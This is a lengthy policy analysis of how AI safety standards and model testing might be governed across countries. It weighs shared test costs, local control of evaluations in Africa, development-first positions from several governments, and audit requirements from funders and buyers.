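Supporters argue that a common standard would help small companies compete, because separate national rules carry fixed costs, which weigh most on small companies. Suppose complying with each country's rules costs $20,000 and a company sells in five countries. The total of $100,000 is 20 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500,000, and 0.02 percent for one that takes in $500 million. If the five countries shared one standard, the smaller company might pay close to $20,000.

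The conclusion holds for companies that export. Digital Green's chatbot also runs in several countries, but many smaller teams serve users in only one, and a new minimum standard would add to their costs. A minimum would not stop anyone from requiring more. If it were lower than the EU's rules for medical devices, the Kampala company would still have to meet those rules before selling a diagnostic chatbot in Lisbon.

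### Sharing the cost of tests

A good safety test takes much more work to write than to run again. Experts have to draft the prompts, agree on what counts as a dangerous answer and review one another's work. Another team can then run the same prompts through its own model.

The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Say that a reviewed test set costs $60,000 to build and $2,000 each time a team uses it. Thirty teams working alone would each pay both amounts:

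30 × ($60,000 + $2,000) = $1,860,000

If they share one test set, they pay for it once:

$60,000 + 30 × $2,000 = $120,000, or $4,000 each

The saving is 94 percent, but only if one test set suits all 30 teams. Some of the work, such as the software that runs the test and the general categories of harm, carries over when the language or use changes, but other work has to be repeated. A new language needs translators, native speakers to check that the prompts sound like real questions, and a new check of any model used as a judge. A new use, such as maternal health instead of farming, needs different experts and new correct answers. Teams also have to run the test again when they change their model, and someone has to replace questions that have become outdated or leaked into training data.

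Suppose that adapting the test set to a new language or use costs $24,000. With k versions in all, the 30 teams together pay

$60,000 + (k − 1) × $24,000 + 30 × $2,000

| Arrangement | Versions | Total cost | Average per team | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each team builds its own | 30 | $1,860,000 | $62,000 | None |
| One shared set | 1 | $120,000 | $4,000 | 94% |
| Shared set adapted for six languages | 6 | $240,000 | $8,000 | 87% |
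| Shared set adapted separately for every team | 30 | $816,000 | $27,200 | 56% |

If adaptation cost as much as starting again, there would be no saving. The averages also don't show how much each team would pay. Twenty teams working in one language could split a $24,000 adaptation and pay $1,200 each, while the only team working in a smaller language would pay the full amount. The developers with the fewest existing tools would therefore pay the most unless a government or funder covered the difference. Skipping the adaptation would be unwise because models can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's account of a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI.

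Working alone may also be the wrong comparison for a team with little money, which would probably not spend $62,000 on a test. For that team, sharing adds a $4,000 expense, which could be worthwhile but isn't a saving. Teams can also share a test set without a government requiring it, so the cost argument supports common tests more directly than it supports common legal requirements.

### Three meanings of a common standard

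Supporters often use "common standard" for three arrangements that governments could adopt separately. A **floor of outcomes** sets how safe a product must be. A **common test method** defines how to measure its safety. Under **mutual recognition**, one country's regulator accepts another country's test results.

| Arrangement | What countries agree on | What each can still decide | Argument it mainly serves |
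|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of outcomes | The worst result they will tolerate | How to test, and whether to demand more | Cross-border harm and equal protection |
| Common test method | How to write, run and score a test | The pass mark | Sharing costs |
| Mutual recognition | Whose results they will accept | Rules on matters the results do not cover | Selling in several countries |

A minimum standard for outcomes doesn't mean much until countries also agree on how to test them. Suppose the standard allows no more than 1 percent of a health chatbot's answers to contain a dangerous dose. If Uganda tested with easy questions and Portugal with hard ones, the same chatbot might pass in Uganda and fail in Portugal. The number of questions matters too. A 200-question test would allow two dangerous answers, and a chatbot with a true rate of 2 percent, twice the limit, would still pass by luck almost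 one time in four.

But agreeing on a method does not produce mutual recognition. A Portuguese regulator might accept the questions and the scoring rule and still distrust the laboratory that ran the test. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal and Guterres's list both include common standards and independent evaluation, but neither includes what would help exporters most, a promise to accept other countries' results.

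Secretary-General Guterres said that no single model of managing AI risk suits every country, and he asked for comparable evaluations and shared terms, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese news report from Bridgetown. His request is closer to a common method, with room for local tests, than to one global rulebook.

### Who would write it

Critics object that a few countries would write the standard to suit their own products, languages and budgets, and that developers elsewhere would have to meet it or lose customers. A standard meant to protect people in poorer countries could then make it harder for local companies there to compete with large foreign ones.

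There are grounds for the suspicion. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 UN report which found that 118 countries took part in none of the major international AI governance initiatives, while seven developed countries took part in all of them. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing nations should not simply receive standards they had little part in making. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, accepted that calls to slow frontier AI were serious but said this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

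Some proposals would make the barrier explicit. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government had signed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants the United States to start a system for testing frontier models that could grow into shared international standards, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. Many of the choices would already be settled by the time other countries joined.

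Supporters reply that developing countries should help write the minimum standard from the start, as Mottley demands. Adams and colleagues want Southern countries to cooperate so that they can negotiate global standards rather than import them. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before joined a discussion on AI. But attending a dialogue is not the same as drafting a test, and a country with nobody trained to evaluate a model will have trouble arguing over how others evaluate theirs. Guterres has proposed a global fund to build that capacity.

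Supporters can also point out that small countries still face foreign rules if they refuse a common standard. The Kampala company already meets EU requirements when it sells in Lisbon, and Uganda had no vote on those. Negotiating a minimum standard would give Uganda some say. But the standard would help the company in Lisbon only if the EU agreed to accept tests done in Uganda, and the EU could adopt the standard without accepting them.

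## The case for standards and tests under local control

The EU could accept safety tests from Uganda only if someone there could run them. Supporters of local control argue that, as well as joining tests run by others, local evaluators need to decide what counts as harm, run the models themselves, publish their findings and repeat the work when a model changes. Otherwise, in their view, Southern countries gain access to testing but still depend on foreign institutions and companies to tell them whether a system is safe.

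### From the paradox of participation to the UN Dialogue

*At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) applies the "paradox of participation", an idea from earlier writing on development, to AI governance. An institution can invite people it used to exclude while the same people as before control the money, the agenda and the final decisions. Attendance figures don't measure influence. Guterres counted 111 newcomers at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but they may or may not have influenced its results.

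Civil-society groups have since made the same complaint about the international AI summits. TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* reports that the organisers of MAP-AI, a set of meetings with more than 500 participants, concluded that Southern civil society's part in the summits was largely symbolic.

In July 2026, shortly before the Dialogue opened in Geneva, two coalitions of Southern organisations extended the complaint about meetings to computing infrastructure. Their statement, CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), argues that a few American and Chinese companies control more than 90 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and that communities in the South depend on infrastructure they do not control. The coalitions want governments to pay for locally led infrastructure and for a public computing facility,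 a "CERN for AI", that researchers in developing countries could use. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) also warns of dependence on foreign AI, including systems trained on developing countries' own data.

These groups accept some common rules. The two coalitions want a "globally agreed minimum floor", though for matters such as dignified work rather than model testing. After the Dialogue, five coalitions asked for both localised evaluations and benchmarks comparable across countries (Global Network Initiative, *Civil Society Read Out Report*, 2026). These groups therefore disagree with supporters of a minimum standard mainly over who writes and runs the tests.

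### Who controls a test

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, supply the most detailed evidence for local control. They call their framework PAAI, after its four dimensions:

- **Power:** who controls the test and the resources it needs.
- **Access:** on what terms evaluators can use those resources, for how long, and whether they run the models themselves or work on someone else's results.
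- **Adequacy:** whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the system.
- **Independence:** whether evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

They divide power into two kinds. *Design authority* is the power to decide what a test covers and how to score it. *Infrastructure authority* is control of the computers, data, funding and model access the test needs. A team can easily have design authority without infrastructure authority.

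Design authority can also be limited to a test's content. Suppose several countries test a health chatbot together, and a Ugandan team writes 50 questions about malaria in Luganda. If someone else decides whether an answer fails when it leaves out a warning sign, that person has authority over the framework and can keep the test from measuring much of what the Ugandan team intended.

Adan and colleagues searched for AI evaluations concerning Africa between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. African institutions or networks led eight, and institutions in Singapore, Britain, the United States and Spain led the other four. Three researchers coded each project separately from public documents, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They sorted the projects into three configurations.

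| Configuration | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | External or shared | External | 4 | None in one, minimal in one, not assessed in two |
| Dependent innovation | African-led | External, or none used | 5 | Partial in three; the other two ran no models |
| Constrained independence | African-led | African-led or partial | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

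Expensive hardware does not explain all of this. In one extractive collaboration, a team in Barcelona trained a model to read fetal ultrasound scans on a single ordinary graphics card and tested it on scans from five African countries. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, but the design and analysis took place in Spain.

Local design might change what a medical test covers and assumes. Kenyan researchers criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. Their alternative, based on clinical guidelines, remained a proposal, and the project ran no models.

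### Kenya's institute, AfroBench and Sunbird AI

Kenya's AI safety institute took part in an extractive collaboration, even though it helped design the test. In July 2025 it joined an international exercise on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to do tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 fraud tasks. Kenya wrote ten of them, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the organisers adapted the rest from public test sets. Kenyan staff also translated tasks into Kiswahili, annotated the results and co-authored the report.

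Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, wrote the annotation guides and led the analysis. Adan and colleagues rate Kenya's independence as minimal because the public record does not show that Kenya could rerun the tasks or change how they were scored.

AfroBench, a test of how well language models work in 64 African languages, is a case of dependent innovation. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) built it with Masakhane, a research community for African languages. They spent about $2,500 each on testing GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and $1,200 on a service that hosts other models. These costs limited which models they could include. They received credits from OpenAI and Google, whose models they were testing, as well as Canadian public money and funding from Microsoft. Adan and colleagues rate the project's independence as partial because its continuation depends on such credits.

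They also classify AfroBench as African-led, which is debatable. Five of its seven authors list Masakhane as an affiliation, but all seven list a Canadian or British institution. Someone who defines local control by where researchers work would classify the project differently.

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, is only partly independent. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's downloadable speech-recognition model, on different amounts of recorded Kinyarwanda. The word error rate fell from 44.4 percent to 12.5 percent with 50 hours of recordings, and to 7.1 percent with all 1,400 hours. They also examined the worst results from a Kikuyu model and found that 38.6 percent had noisy or unclear reference transcripts. In those cases the fault may have been in the transcripts, which a team in charge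 of its own data can correct.

A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the computing. Adan and colleagues rate Sunbird's independence as high because no technology company could withdraw its resources or restrict what it published. They estimate that the study used about 20 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors that run AI models), but the training times Akera and colleagues list add up to about 86 hours, which is still modest.

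The only other project with high independence was SAfriSenti, in which South African universities tested whether models could recognise the sentiment of tweets in five languages. They used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteer annotators. Neither Sunbird nor SAfriSenti tested whether a model was safe. Adan and colleagues classed three projects as multilingual safety testing and rated their independence as none, minimal and partial.

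### Who ran the models in the joint tests

To check whether the African cases simply reflect a shortage of money, Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in all three joint tests that the international network of AI safety institutes had published. Ten institutes belonged to the network for the first two tests, and nine took part in the last, which gives 29 records. Seven of these have no data, shown as a dash in the table, because the report on the 2024 pilot lists only the United States, Britain and Singapore, which led it.

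| Institute | 2024 pilot | Early 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Analysis only | Did not take part |
| Japan | – | Led and ran models | Language work and analysis |
| Australia | – | Helped design and ran models | Helped design and ran models |
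| France | – | Helped design | Helped design and ran models |
| South Korea | – | Language work and analysis | Helped design and ran models |
| EU AI Office | – | Analysis only | Ran models |
| Canada | – | Language work and analysis | Language work and analysis |
| Kenya | – | Language work and analysis | Helped design |

Every institute that led a test also ran models in it. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked in early 2025. Singapore ran two models in all ten languages and wrote the annotation guide, while Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin. Kenya annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis.

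By the July test, Kenya had moved from annotation to writing tasks. Australia, France and South Korea also contributed to the design without leading it, but all three ran models, while Kenya has no documented model runs in either exercise. Automatic scoring in July was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya's annotators were well placed to notice its faults, but they did not control the scoring system.

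Canada complicates the argument. Its institute translated and annotated Cantonese and Farsi, but there is no record of it running a model either, and it had less documented influence over design than Kenya. National poverty therefore cannot fully explain who ran the models, and the table gives little evidence that the network singled out its only African member. Adan and colleagues conclude that the way the network organises joint tests matters, as well as each member's resources.

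The same role can still have different consequences for Canada and Kenya. Canada has public research funds and large AI institutes, some of which supported AfroBench, so it could probably run similar tests at home, while Kenya has fewer alternatives. Either country might also have preferred to concentrate on languages, but the reports do not record what each asked for.

### Computing power, credits and dollar prices

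Only 5 percent of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power, according to a 2024 UN Development Programme estimate that Adan and colleagues cite. The estimate covers AI work in general, and there is no equivalent figure for testing.

More computing power has since become available. In February 2026, the Nairobi AI Forum announced access to it for 130 innovators across Africa, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). Italy's ambassador to Kenya said the supply was 1.5 million GPU-hours, distributed with the Italian computing centre Cineca, plus credits from Amazon and Microsoft (Embassy of Italy in Nairobi, 2026). If the innovators shared those hours equally, each would get about 11,500, more than 130 times what Sunbird used for training.

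For a study of a small model, the amount of computing may matter less than the terms on which it is provided. The forum's computing came from an Italian centre and two American companies, and it was for products in areas such as food security and local-language speech, not safety testing. Research money in Kenya also comes mainly from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026).

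Company credits are a weak basis for repeated tests. Amazon's research credits run in 12-month cycles, and OpenAI does not disclose how long its researchers' access lasts. Adan and colleagues found no programme that offers long-term access with automatic renewal, and no commercial programme that discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. IrokoBench, another African-language test, relied on five short-term sources. If an evaluator's credits run out just before a company updates its model, perhaps nobody will check whether the new version is worse.

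Dollar prices add another risk, because tests become more expensive when the local currency falls. At 100 units of local currency to the dollar, the $6,200 AfroBench test would cost 620,000 units. If the currency lost a fifth of its value, the rate would rise to 125 and the test would cost 775,000 units, or 25 percent more. Speakers of low-resource languages also pay more for the same amount of useful output, according to research that Adan and colleagues cite. This is partly because companies often charge by the token, and models tend to split words in these languages into more tokens.

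### Is the link true by definition?

Adan and colleagues stress that design authority alone never raised a project above partial independence. They acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

Their coding rules create a bigger problem. Under these rules, a team is partially independent if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. A team that designs its own test but borrows its computers therefore cannot rate higher than partially independent, however freely it works. The pattern they stress follows from the rules and would have appeared in any sample.

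Stronger evidence would show that dependence had affected evaluators' work, for example that a company cut off credits after a bad result or that researchers dropped a test to keep their access. None of the 12 case descriptions includes such an event. Ojo and colleagues used credits from OpenAI and Google and still reported that both companies' models did much worse in African languages than in English. So far, the cases show that evaluators are vulnerable to pressure but don't show that anyone has exploited this, although subtler pressure could leave no trace in public documents.

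Some ratings also depend on close judgments. Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control because a company cannot withdraw it during the funded period. But Sunbird will need a new grant when its current one ends, and under a stricter rule SAfriSenti might be the only project with high independence. They also code company credits as giving partial control to Lelapa AI, a South African company, but no control to AfroBench. This difference might be justified because AfroBench needed access to models that only their owners could run.

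Kenya may have had more freedom than its ratings suggest. Vij and colleagues report that Singapore put the multilingual test's prompts and metrics on its open-source testing platform, and both models tested were open-weight. Anyone with suitable computers and staff could repeat much of that test without asking permission.

Twelve projects are also too few to support general claims about Africa, and they are not a random sample. Teams that gave up for lack of computing power probably published nothing, so the sample could understate the shortage. Two of the 12 cases are Kenya's roles in the joint tests, so the joint-test records are not a fully independent check on the African findings.

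### What would transfer control

Some of the remedies make sense even if the ratings are uncertain. Adan and colleagues turn their framework into conditions for joint tests and apply those conditions to Kenya's role in the July 2025 exercise.

| Dimension | What they propose for each participant | Kenya in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Design authority | Lead at least one type of harm or group of tasks, including its scoring | Partly met |
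| Infrastructure authority | Receive computing and model access directly | Not met |
| Access | Have written, multi-year terms | Not shown in public records |
| Adequacy | Have tasks that reflect local risks, and automatic scoring checked in each language | Partly met |
| Independence | Be free to publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly met |

The first condition addresses the objection that local control would make results impossible to compare. If Kenya set the rules for fraud and France set them for privacy, each would use the other's rules when testing for the other harm. Results would stay comparable, and no single institute would decide everything. But giving every participant something to lead would take more time and staff, because the July exercise had nine participants and only two strands.

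Outside joint tests, Adan and colleagues want governments and international bodies to fund institutions instead of single projects, and to give them multi-year funding, dedicated computers and authority over priorities. Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, so dedicated computers would fill the main documented gap. Funders can support organisations as well as studies. The Hewlett Foundation's *Sunbird AI*, for instance, lists strengthening the organisation among the grant's goals.

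AI companies would have to give testers renewable access for several years, including to a model's internal workings when a test requires it. This is hard to achieve because companies have commercial and security reasons to keep the right to withdraw access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard would start with buyers instead, because they think funding for testing follows demand.

Finally, Adan and colleagues want evaluators with few resources to help write the standards for evaluation. They point to AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent testing that covers matters such as access, computing and time. Organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure did most of the drafting. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documents all of AEF-1's minimum conditions, though few academic evaluations anywhere would.

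Some African governments have begun to build their own institutions. In September 2026, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* reported that discussions on AI safety had gained momentum after a session between the Kenyan and French presidents. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* says the new centre aims to reduce dependence on external assessments. Whether such bodies give local evaluators more control will depend on who pays for their computers and who writes their scoring rules.

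Local control can also mean control by a local government. A national institute could own its computers and design its own tests, but its staff might still be afraid to criticise a facial recognition system that their ministry had bought. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that PAAI does not cover legal protection for auditors.

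## The case for development first and few new rules

A national testing institute needs money, computers and trained staff, and some governments would rather use these to get AI into clinics, schools and farms. They think the greater danger for a poor country is that its people will miss most of AI's benefits. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

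The argument starts from what people have now. A farmer who cannot use FarmerChat may get no advice at all, so an imperfect chatbot should be compared with no adviser. If the chatbot does more good than harm, each month of delay leaves farmers worse off. These losses are also hard to see, because a patient never finds out that a missing tool would have caught their illness. Patients misled by a chatbot can complain, which gives regulators a reason to be too cautious.

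Governments that regulate early may also choose the wrong rules. The EU agreed to postpone its duties for high-risk AI only three months before most of them were due to apply. A country that had copied the original timetable would have burdened its companies with duties that their European competitors did not yet have.

### Nigeria, Argentina, India and Pakistan

In September 2026, Vice President Kashim Shettima delivered a statement to the UN General Assembly for Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, saying, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." The speech, published in Premium Times as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hand and save a life in a surgeon's. The comparison fits deliberate misuse better than accidents, since a chatbot that invents a pesticide dose can hurt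 a farmer even though nobody meant any harm.

Nigeria still enforces the laws it has. Its competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 for taking Nigerians' data without authorisation, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025). Kashifu Inuwa, who heads the country's information technology agency, also wants AI to expand people's abilities without deepening inequality, according to Vanguard's *UNGA 81* (2026).

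President Javier Milei of Argentina objects to AI regulation on principle. Jahangir and Hendrix quote him as saying that government control over innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He wants Argentina to be the most competitive place in the world to develop AI, and told the Assembly that the country had the minerals, energy and talent. His government has also proposed a new type of company that could run its ordinary business without employees, according to CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales para empresas* (2026). Milei said that advances in AI called for prudence but not fear.

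*India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (IANS, 2026) reports that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including its own models, and warned that misuse of AI was sharpening bias. His argument is mainly about who decides, and a country could use the same right to regulate strictly. India once told technology companies to get government approval before launching new AI tools, but withdrew the requirement after the industry objected.

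Pakistan took a middle position. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, wanted regulation and human control at every stage of AI development. But Dar feared that a few countries would lead frontier AI development and use restrictions to hold others back. He said decisions about AI's risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

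These four governments agree that they should not have to wait for permission from richer countries, but they disagree about regulation. Milei opposes regulating in advance, while Dar wants more rules as long as every country helps write them.

### What African governments emphasise

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined how African governments talk about AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten countries and the African Union, dated 2023 to 2026. They also read national strategies and policy frameworks from 13 countries, along with the African Union's strategy. There were too few documents for automated text analysis, so they rated each one by hand for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety. For strategies, they also rated how detailed the implementation plans were.

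All 14 strategies rated high for emphasis on development, as did the speeches of every government except Morocco's, which rated medium. Attention to safety varied much more. The table shows the nine countries for which Iluobe and Selvan rated both strategies and speeches, and the African Union. "Development champions" speak mainly about growth, "governance advocates" put more weight on responsible use, and "strategic balancers" combine the two.

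| Government | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
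| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development champion |

Four governments gave safety less attention in speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa gave it more. A minister's enthusiastic speech therefore does not reliably reflect the country's written policy. Nigeria's strategy, for example, includes a formal framework for assessing risks.

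Where governments did discuss safety, they mostly meant what Iluobe and Selvan call *proximate* risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and misuse of personal data. Governments said little about *structural* risks, such as a few companies or states gaining too much power, or advanced systems pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare. But Iluobe and Selvan report that Kenya's strategy mentions the power of technology platforms and "data colonialism", so their conclusion that existing frameworks seem to ignore structural risks entirely goes too far.

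The ratings have other limits. Iluobe and Selvan do not report checking whether another reader would have given the same ratings. They left out some documents because of language and chose speeches in which AI was a central subject. The countries they studied are also among the most active in Africa on AI policy, so governments elsewhere may pay even less attention to safety.

Iluobe and Selvan do not share the development-first view, but they describe one argument for it, that safety may be like a luxury good, which governments buy once they have met more basic needs. They answer that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already happening, and that large technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent. The first answer is a good reason to act on present harms, but a much weaker reason for a health ministry to spend scarce staff time on the risks of future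 models.

### Evidence that people benefit

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a tutor built on Google's Gemini model. After eight weeks of teacher-led use, maths scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher, more than a typical year's progress. That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor could widen the gap between pupils even while raising the average.

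The evidence from health care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes during a visit. They compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics by clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians looked for errors and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which partnered with Penda on the study.

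The Nairobi study's main result was a reduction in medical errors, which is itself a safety improvement, though the study found no significant difference in how patients said they were recovering. The tutoring study measured maths scores, which cannot show whether the tutor gave any child an upsetting or dangerous answer.

Both tools also worked alongside a professional. A teacher led the lessons in Sierra Leone, and a clinician made the decisions in Nairobi. A farmer who follows a chatbot's advice alone has nobody to catch a mistake, so neither result transfers directly to FarmerChat. The studies are still good evidence that delaying a useful tool can leave people worse off. They also show why testing matters, because without a comparison group nobody would know how much either tool had helped.

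### Open-weight models and the fear of losing them

Dar's fear of exclusion applies especially to open-weight models. Digital Green could adapt Llama 3 8B cheaply only because Meta had released the weights. A team can keep such a model on its own computers, so the maker can't raise the price or withdraw access later.

Some safety rules could make companies less willing to release model weights. Suppose a law made the original developer liable for whatever anyone did with an altered copy. The developer cannot monitor or recall those copies, so it might offer the model only through its own servers. Small teams abroad could keep using the copies they had already downloaded, but they could not download later versions and would gradually fall behind as closed models improved.

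How likely this is depends on the rule. A requirement to test only the very largest models before release, for example, would not affect most of the models that small teams can afford to run. A ban on releasing any model that someone could misuse would be far more damaging, because almost any general-purpose model can be misused.

China presents its open models as a way out of this dependence. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, though they are some months behind the best closed models. Global Times' *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, covers a forum in Cairo where speakers praised these models. Gustavo Lema of the Latin American Council of Social Sciences said they could help more countries develop AI for local needs. The report also describes a disaster-monitoring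 platform that Fudan University in Shanghai built with a research centre in Egypt.

The report is state media coverage of China's own policy, and it gives no figures on how many teams use Chinese models or how well they work. In it, Essam Sharaf, a former Egyptian prime minister, warned that AI could make the Global South more dependent on foreign software, data and computing power. He recommended joint training and more applications in local languages. An open Chinese model gives a Kenyan team another supplier, but a foreign company still decides whether to release the next version.

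### When a delay is worth it

Many rules would cost a small team very little. The American frontier laws do not apply to it, and a duty to report serious harm requires only record-keeping until harm occurs. Approval before launch is more expensive, because the team has to pay salaries while it waits. A large company can rely on income from its other products in the meantime, but a start-up with one product may run out of money.

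Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the product is. The following figures are invented. A service has 10,000 users a month and gives each an average benefit worth $5. One user in 1,000 suffers a loss of $1,000, which is an average harm of $1 per user. The net benefit is therefore

10,000 × ($5 − $1) = $40,000 a month

Suppose that testing the service first would halve the harm and save $5,000 a month afterwards. A three-month delay for testing would cost $120,000 in lost benefit, which the savings would take two years to recover. A two-week delay would cost about $20,000, which they would recover in four months.

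But if one user in 250 suffered the same loss, the average harm would be $4 and the net benefit only $10,000 a month. Testing would then save $20,000 a month, and within six weeks the savings would cover the cost of even a three-month delay. The development-first argument, which is strong in the first case, fails here. A government can't tell which case it faces until somebody has measured how often the service does harm. This uncertainty favours short tests before launch, or a small trial with close monitoring, over a long approval process or no check at all.

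### People who never chose the system

The calculation also adds one person's gain to another person's loss. That is easier to accept when the same people take the risk and get the benefit, and when they can refuse. A farmer can ignore a chatbot's advice or ask a neighbour, but a resident of Buenos Aires could not easily avoid the city's facial recognition cameras, and a family in Telangana has no say in how Samagra Vedika matches its records.

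Private use can also harm bystanders. Iluobe and Selvan describe how altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. The voters who heard the clips had not agreed to be involved, and faster adoption would not have protected them.

Milei's promise of limited liability makes this problem worse. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they put into it. If a company holds $10,000 and its AI agent causes $200,000 of damage, the victims can recover at most 5 percent of their losses unless the company has insurance. Ordinary companies also have limited liability, but they usually have employees who can notice a problem and stop it. Civil society groups in Argentina warn that companies without staff could escape responsibility altogether. A government could largely answer this objection by requiring insurance,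 but that would raise costs for the start-ups it wants to attract.

Supporters of few rules can concede these cases without giving up their main argument. A city could face strict duties before it installs facial recognition, while a farming service that people choose to use could launch with very few. Most of the burden would then fall on public agencies rather than on the small companies that governments want to encourage.

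### Have light rules brought more building?

Africa's experience suggests that light regulation is not enough to produce an AI industry, and that rules are not the main obstacle there. Binding rules covered fewer than 5 percent of the topics that Adams and colleagues examined on the continent. Yet Africa accounts for less than 0.5 percent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, according to a 2024 estimate that Iluobe and Selvan cite.

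The comparison does not prove that rules are harmless. African developers also lack computing power, investment and reliable electricity, and strict rules could still have made things worse. Argentina will be a better test if Milei keeps his promises, but it is too early for results. Even when results come, it would be hard to separate the effect of light regulation from that of tax breaks.

The Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, argues that regulation can help businesses by making the future more predictable. It cites studies in which countries with stronger contract enforcement and more efficient trade rules attracted more foreign investment. These studies are weak evidence about AI safety law, because a company that values contract enforcement may still avoid a country that takes a year to approve its chatbot.

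The Institute also argues that government inaction is not neutral, because it lets risks and inequalities grow. Iluobe and Selvan add that governments find it hard to reverse early decisions about infrastructure and standards. Supporters of development first can reply that laws are hard to reverse too, and that they are not proposing inaction. Nigeria used existing law against Meta, and India's guidelines recommend filling gaps as they appear. This approach is reasonable where a regulator has the staff to notice a gap and the power to act on it. If a country without such a regulator waits for harm to appear, the harm may go unrecorded.

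The case for development first is strongest on how to spend scarce public money. Nearly 43 percent of people in the Global South still lack internet access, according to the Tony Blair Institute. A government could well save more lives by spending its next million dollars on connecting rural clinics than on drafting an AI act. It could still require a basic safety test for any software it buys for those clinics, at a small fraction of that sum.

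## The case for making funders and buyers require audits

A government buying software for rural clinics, or a charity funding a farming chatbot, can refuse any product that hasn't been independently tested. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing for the non-profit arm of Eticas, argue that such requirements are the quickest way to get AI systems checked in countries with few binding rules. In their view, methods for auditing AI already exist, and skilled auditors appear wherever someone pays for their work. But hardly anyone in the Global South has both the power to insist on an audit and a reason to do so. A developer gains little by inviting criticism, and an agency may not want to learn that a system it bought is failing.

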